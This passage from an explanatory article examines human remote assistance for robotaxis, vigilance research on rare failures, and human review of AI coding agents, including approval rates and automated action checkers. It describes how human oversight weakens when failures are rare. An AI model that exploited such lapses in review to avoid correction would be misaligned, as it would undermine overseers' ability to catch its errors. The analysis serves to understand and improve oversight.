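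Because the number of rides fell slightly, stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4. The cars drove nearly half of their third-quarter miles without a passenger, and an empty car can get stuck as easily as a full one. A lift that needed outside help once every 25 trips would soon be taken out of service.

The figure probably counts what California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, calls stoppage events, in which a car stops for at least 30 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. If so, it leaves out requests that agents answer in less than 30 seconds, and the total number of requests is higher. It may also include some cars that would have moved without help. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary.

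One flat quarter is weak evidence that Waymo has stopped improving. During those months the company was returning to freeways and preparing to enter new areas, where its cars probably need human help more often. But this is the only public rate, and it doesn't yet show the continued improvement that Waymo expected.

### How many people a fleet needs

A simple formula gives the number of agents who are busy at an average moment:

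busy agents = fleet miles per hour × requests per mile × hours per request

In February, Waymo's vehicles together drove about 23,800 miles every hour. At California's rate of stops per mile, they would have had about 117 stops an hour. If each stop took an agent three minutes, only six agents on average would have been busy with them. The other 64 would have been answering quicker questions, dealing with crashes and towing, or waiting.

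Requests arrive in bunches, so some have to wait. A common rule for staffing call centers is to take the average number of busy agents and add about twice its square root. A small fleet that keeps one agent busy therefore needs three on duty, while a fleet a hundred times larger needs 120, not 300. Growing that much can cut a company's staff per car by 60%, even if its software doesn't improve. Part of the difference between Pony.ai's ratio and Waymo's may come from fleet size.

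The total help a fleet needs can grow even as the help needed per mile approaches zero. Suppose a fleet's mileage doubles every year, its cars need help only with types of failure they have never encountered, and each new type takes an agent the same amount of time. The table shows the change after ten years, when the fleet drives 1,024 times as far each year.

| Spread of the failure types | Help per mile | Total help per year |
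|---|---|---|
| Each type half as likely as the last | 1/1,024 of the original | About the same |
| Power law, β = 2 | 1/32 | 32 times as much |
| Power law, β = 1.25 | 1/4 | 256 times as much |

With either power law, the company needs more people every year while the fleet is growing fast, even though each car needs less help. Once yearly mileage levels off, the number of people needed falls too, but it never reaches zero if changes on the road keep producing new types of failure.

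Waymo's cars drove 0.9 million miles in California in May 2024, 5.3 million in May 2025 and 9.7 million in May 2026, according to state filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut. To keep its agents' total work constant, Waymo would have had to cut their time per mile by 83% in the first year and 45% in the second. "Materially reduced" could mean a larger or smaller cut. The agents' total work has probably grown since the spring, because mileage has risen while the rate of stops has stayed flat.

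The time each request takes can also change. Engineers tend to eliminate the common, easy requests first, as Motional did with static obstacles, and the unusual ones that remain may take an adviser longer. If requests per mile fell to a tenth but each took three times as long, the workload per mile would fall only to 30% of its original level.

### When every car asks at once

The call-center rule assumes that cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes requests confirmation from an agent before proceeding and waits for the answer. By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

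The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual level, and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood at dark intersections while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

Most of the software's driving during the San Francisco outage was good. Waymo told Insurance Journal that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The cars drove away from over 96% of the stops that lasted two minutes or more, and people had to retrieve them from the rest. Some of those stops were unrelated to dark signals.

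A rough calculation shows how such a surge can exceed the available staff. At one agent per 43 vehicles, 829 cars would normally have about 19 agents. If each car asked one question every ten minutes during a blackout, and each answer took a minute, 83 agents would be kept busy, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

The delays also affected emergency services. First responders moved two Waymo cars by hand, and the city's transport agency, SFMTA, reported three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. This fails the lift test, because some of the cars got in other people's way while waiting for an answer.

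Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests from cars for help with dead traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request help less often. These changes apply a correction loop to the human help itself, and they should make the next blackout easier to handle. But Waymo also relies on incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, so it still needs people for large emergencies.

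An earthquake could be much worse, since it might block roads and cut phone connections as well as power. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't ask for proof that companies could handle one. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its advisers are and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. This is a sensible precaution, but Zoox is also clearly admitting that the number of advisers limits the number of cars.

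### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote help can keep a robotaxi safe only if four things go right:

1. The car knows when to ask.
2. The adviser understands the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The adviser has the time and the control needed to resolve it.
4. The adviser rarely makes a dangerous mistake, because the car may have no way of catching it.

Waymo's cars have failed on at least three of these. When the software fault in Austin sent cars past school buses, they detected no problem, so they requested no help. In the blackout, the advisers ran out of time. On January 12, an adviser wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

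Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of the January case, and with good reason. A car can reject a suggested path into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But in the January case, the car requested help because it couldn't resolve the question about the bus on its own, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

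Koopman's second condition is hard to check from outside. A live picture may not show whether a person lying in the road was hit or has just tripped, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. He thinks an adviser may need tens of seconds or longer to work this out, whereas Waymo reports an average response time of "a matter of seconds". Both can be right if most questions are easy, but an adviser who is used to answering quickly may answer a hard question too soon.

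Markey's office also criticizes the median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds on the connection to the Philippines, compared with 150 for Waymo's American centers. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely. An adviser already takes several seconds to look and decide, so another tenth of a second makes little difference, and a misunderstanding is a much greater danger.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held independently in 99% of requests, at least one would fail in about 4% of requests. Most of those failures would only cause a delay, but Waymo's California cars stopped for help more than 1,700 times a day in the third quarter, so even a small share of dangerous errors would add up.

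Koopman concludes that robotaxis can't yet operate in general use without remote assistants, except under very tight restrictions. Waymo replies that its cars can pull over safely if they lose contact. Pulling over is a good solution for one car on a quiet street, but a weaker one for hundreds of cars in a blackout, and it doesn't address cases where a remote assistant responds promptly with wrong advice.

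### Why people supervise worse as failures become rarer

Unlike an adviser, who waits for questions, a safety driver has to watch for failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this gets harder as the machine improves. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. They also lose their skills without practice, and then have to take over in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal.

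Bainbridge relied on experiments from the 1940s by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect of rarity itself in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

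A driver watching a road is doing a different task, and a mistake there has real consequences. But if the same miss rates applied, a car that failed 50 times less often would have only about 12 times fewer unnoticed failures. The car would still be safer, but a developer who assumed that drivers always catch 93% of failures would underestimate the number they miss by a factor of four. The correction loop would also lose more of the rare failures, which are the most important ones to record.

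Real supervisors can do worse than volunteers in a laboratory. Federal investigators found that the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had been looking at a phone. Companies try to prevent such lapses among remote staff too. May Mobility's letter describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's advisers work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

Waymo's agents respond only to requests, so they avoid much of the boredom of watching. But safety then depends on the car requesting help when it needs it. An agent who correctly answers "yes" to hundreds of similar questions may also still struggle to notice the rare one that should get a "no".

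### Coding agents and the work of review

AI agents that write code or do office work pose the same problem, except that users can decide how closely to supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

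Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Each session took less human work, but the total may not have fallen, since people may have started more sessions. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so current figures may be quite different.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic studied individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, including agents for office work. It estimated that 73% of these actions came from agents with some kind of human involvement, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People could review those few actions and leave most of the others alone, but the agents would have to reliably recognize which actions need review, which is also the difficulty with cars.

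Human involvement can also be a formality. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" is more likely to miss a harmful one. The company has since offered a mode in which a program checks actions instead of the user. This reduces human work, but it is safer only if the program misses fewer dangerous actions than a tired person would.

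When agents do more of the work, checking the results can take up the time they save. If a firm's developers use AI to write twice as many changes to its programs, and colleagues review each change before accepting it, those colleagues have twice as many changes to review, even if the share they later reverse stays the same.

The firm then gets twice as many changes without an obvious drop in quality. But if developers review every change as carefully as before, each has twice as much reviewing to do. To avoid that, they have to spend half as long on each change or leave some of the checking to AI. If the share of changes reversed stays the same, the number of reversals also doubles. Developers reverse a change only when they notice a fault in it, so the share doesn't count the faults they miss.

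The staffing formula also applies here if changes per day replace miles, the share of changes that a person reviews replaces requests per mile, and the time per review replaces the time per request. A firm that doubles its changes per day has to halve either the share reviewed or the time per review to keep the workload constant. Reviewing a smaller share is the obvious choice, provided the firm knows which tasks an agent does reliably.

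A single success is poor evidence that a system needs no human. An agent that gets a monthly report right 97% of the time will almost certainly pass a single trial, but it has a 31% chance of making at least one mistake in a year. If nobody can tell in advance which report will be wrong, someone has to check all twelve.

Coding agents could also take over much of the engineer's role in the correction loop, which Waymo has already partly automated. If agents write more of the fixes, the remaining human work will shift toward judging whether a fix is safe. The release that later sent Waymo's cars past school buses shows why that judgment matters. But as the fixes improve, reviewers will find it harder to stay alert for a bad one.
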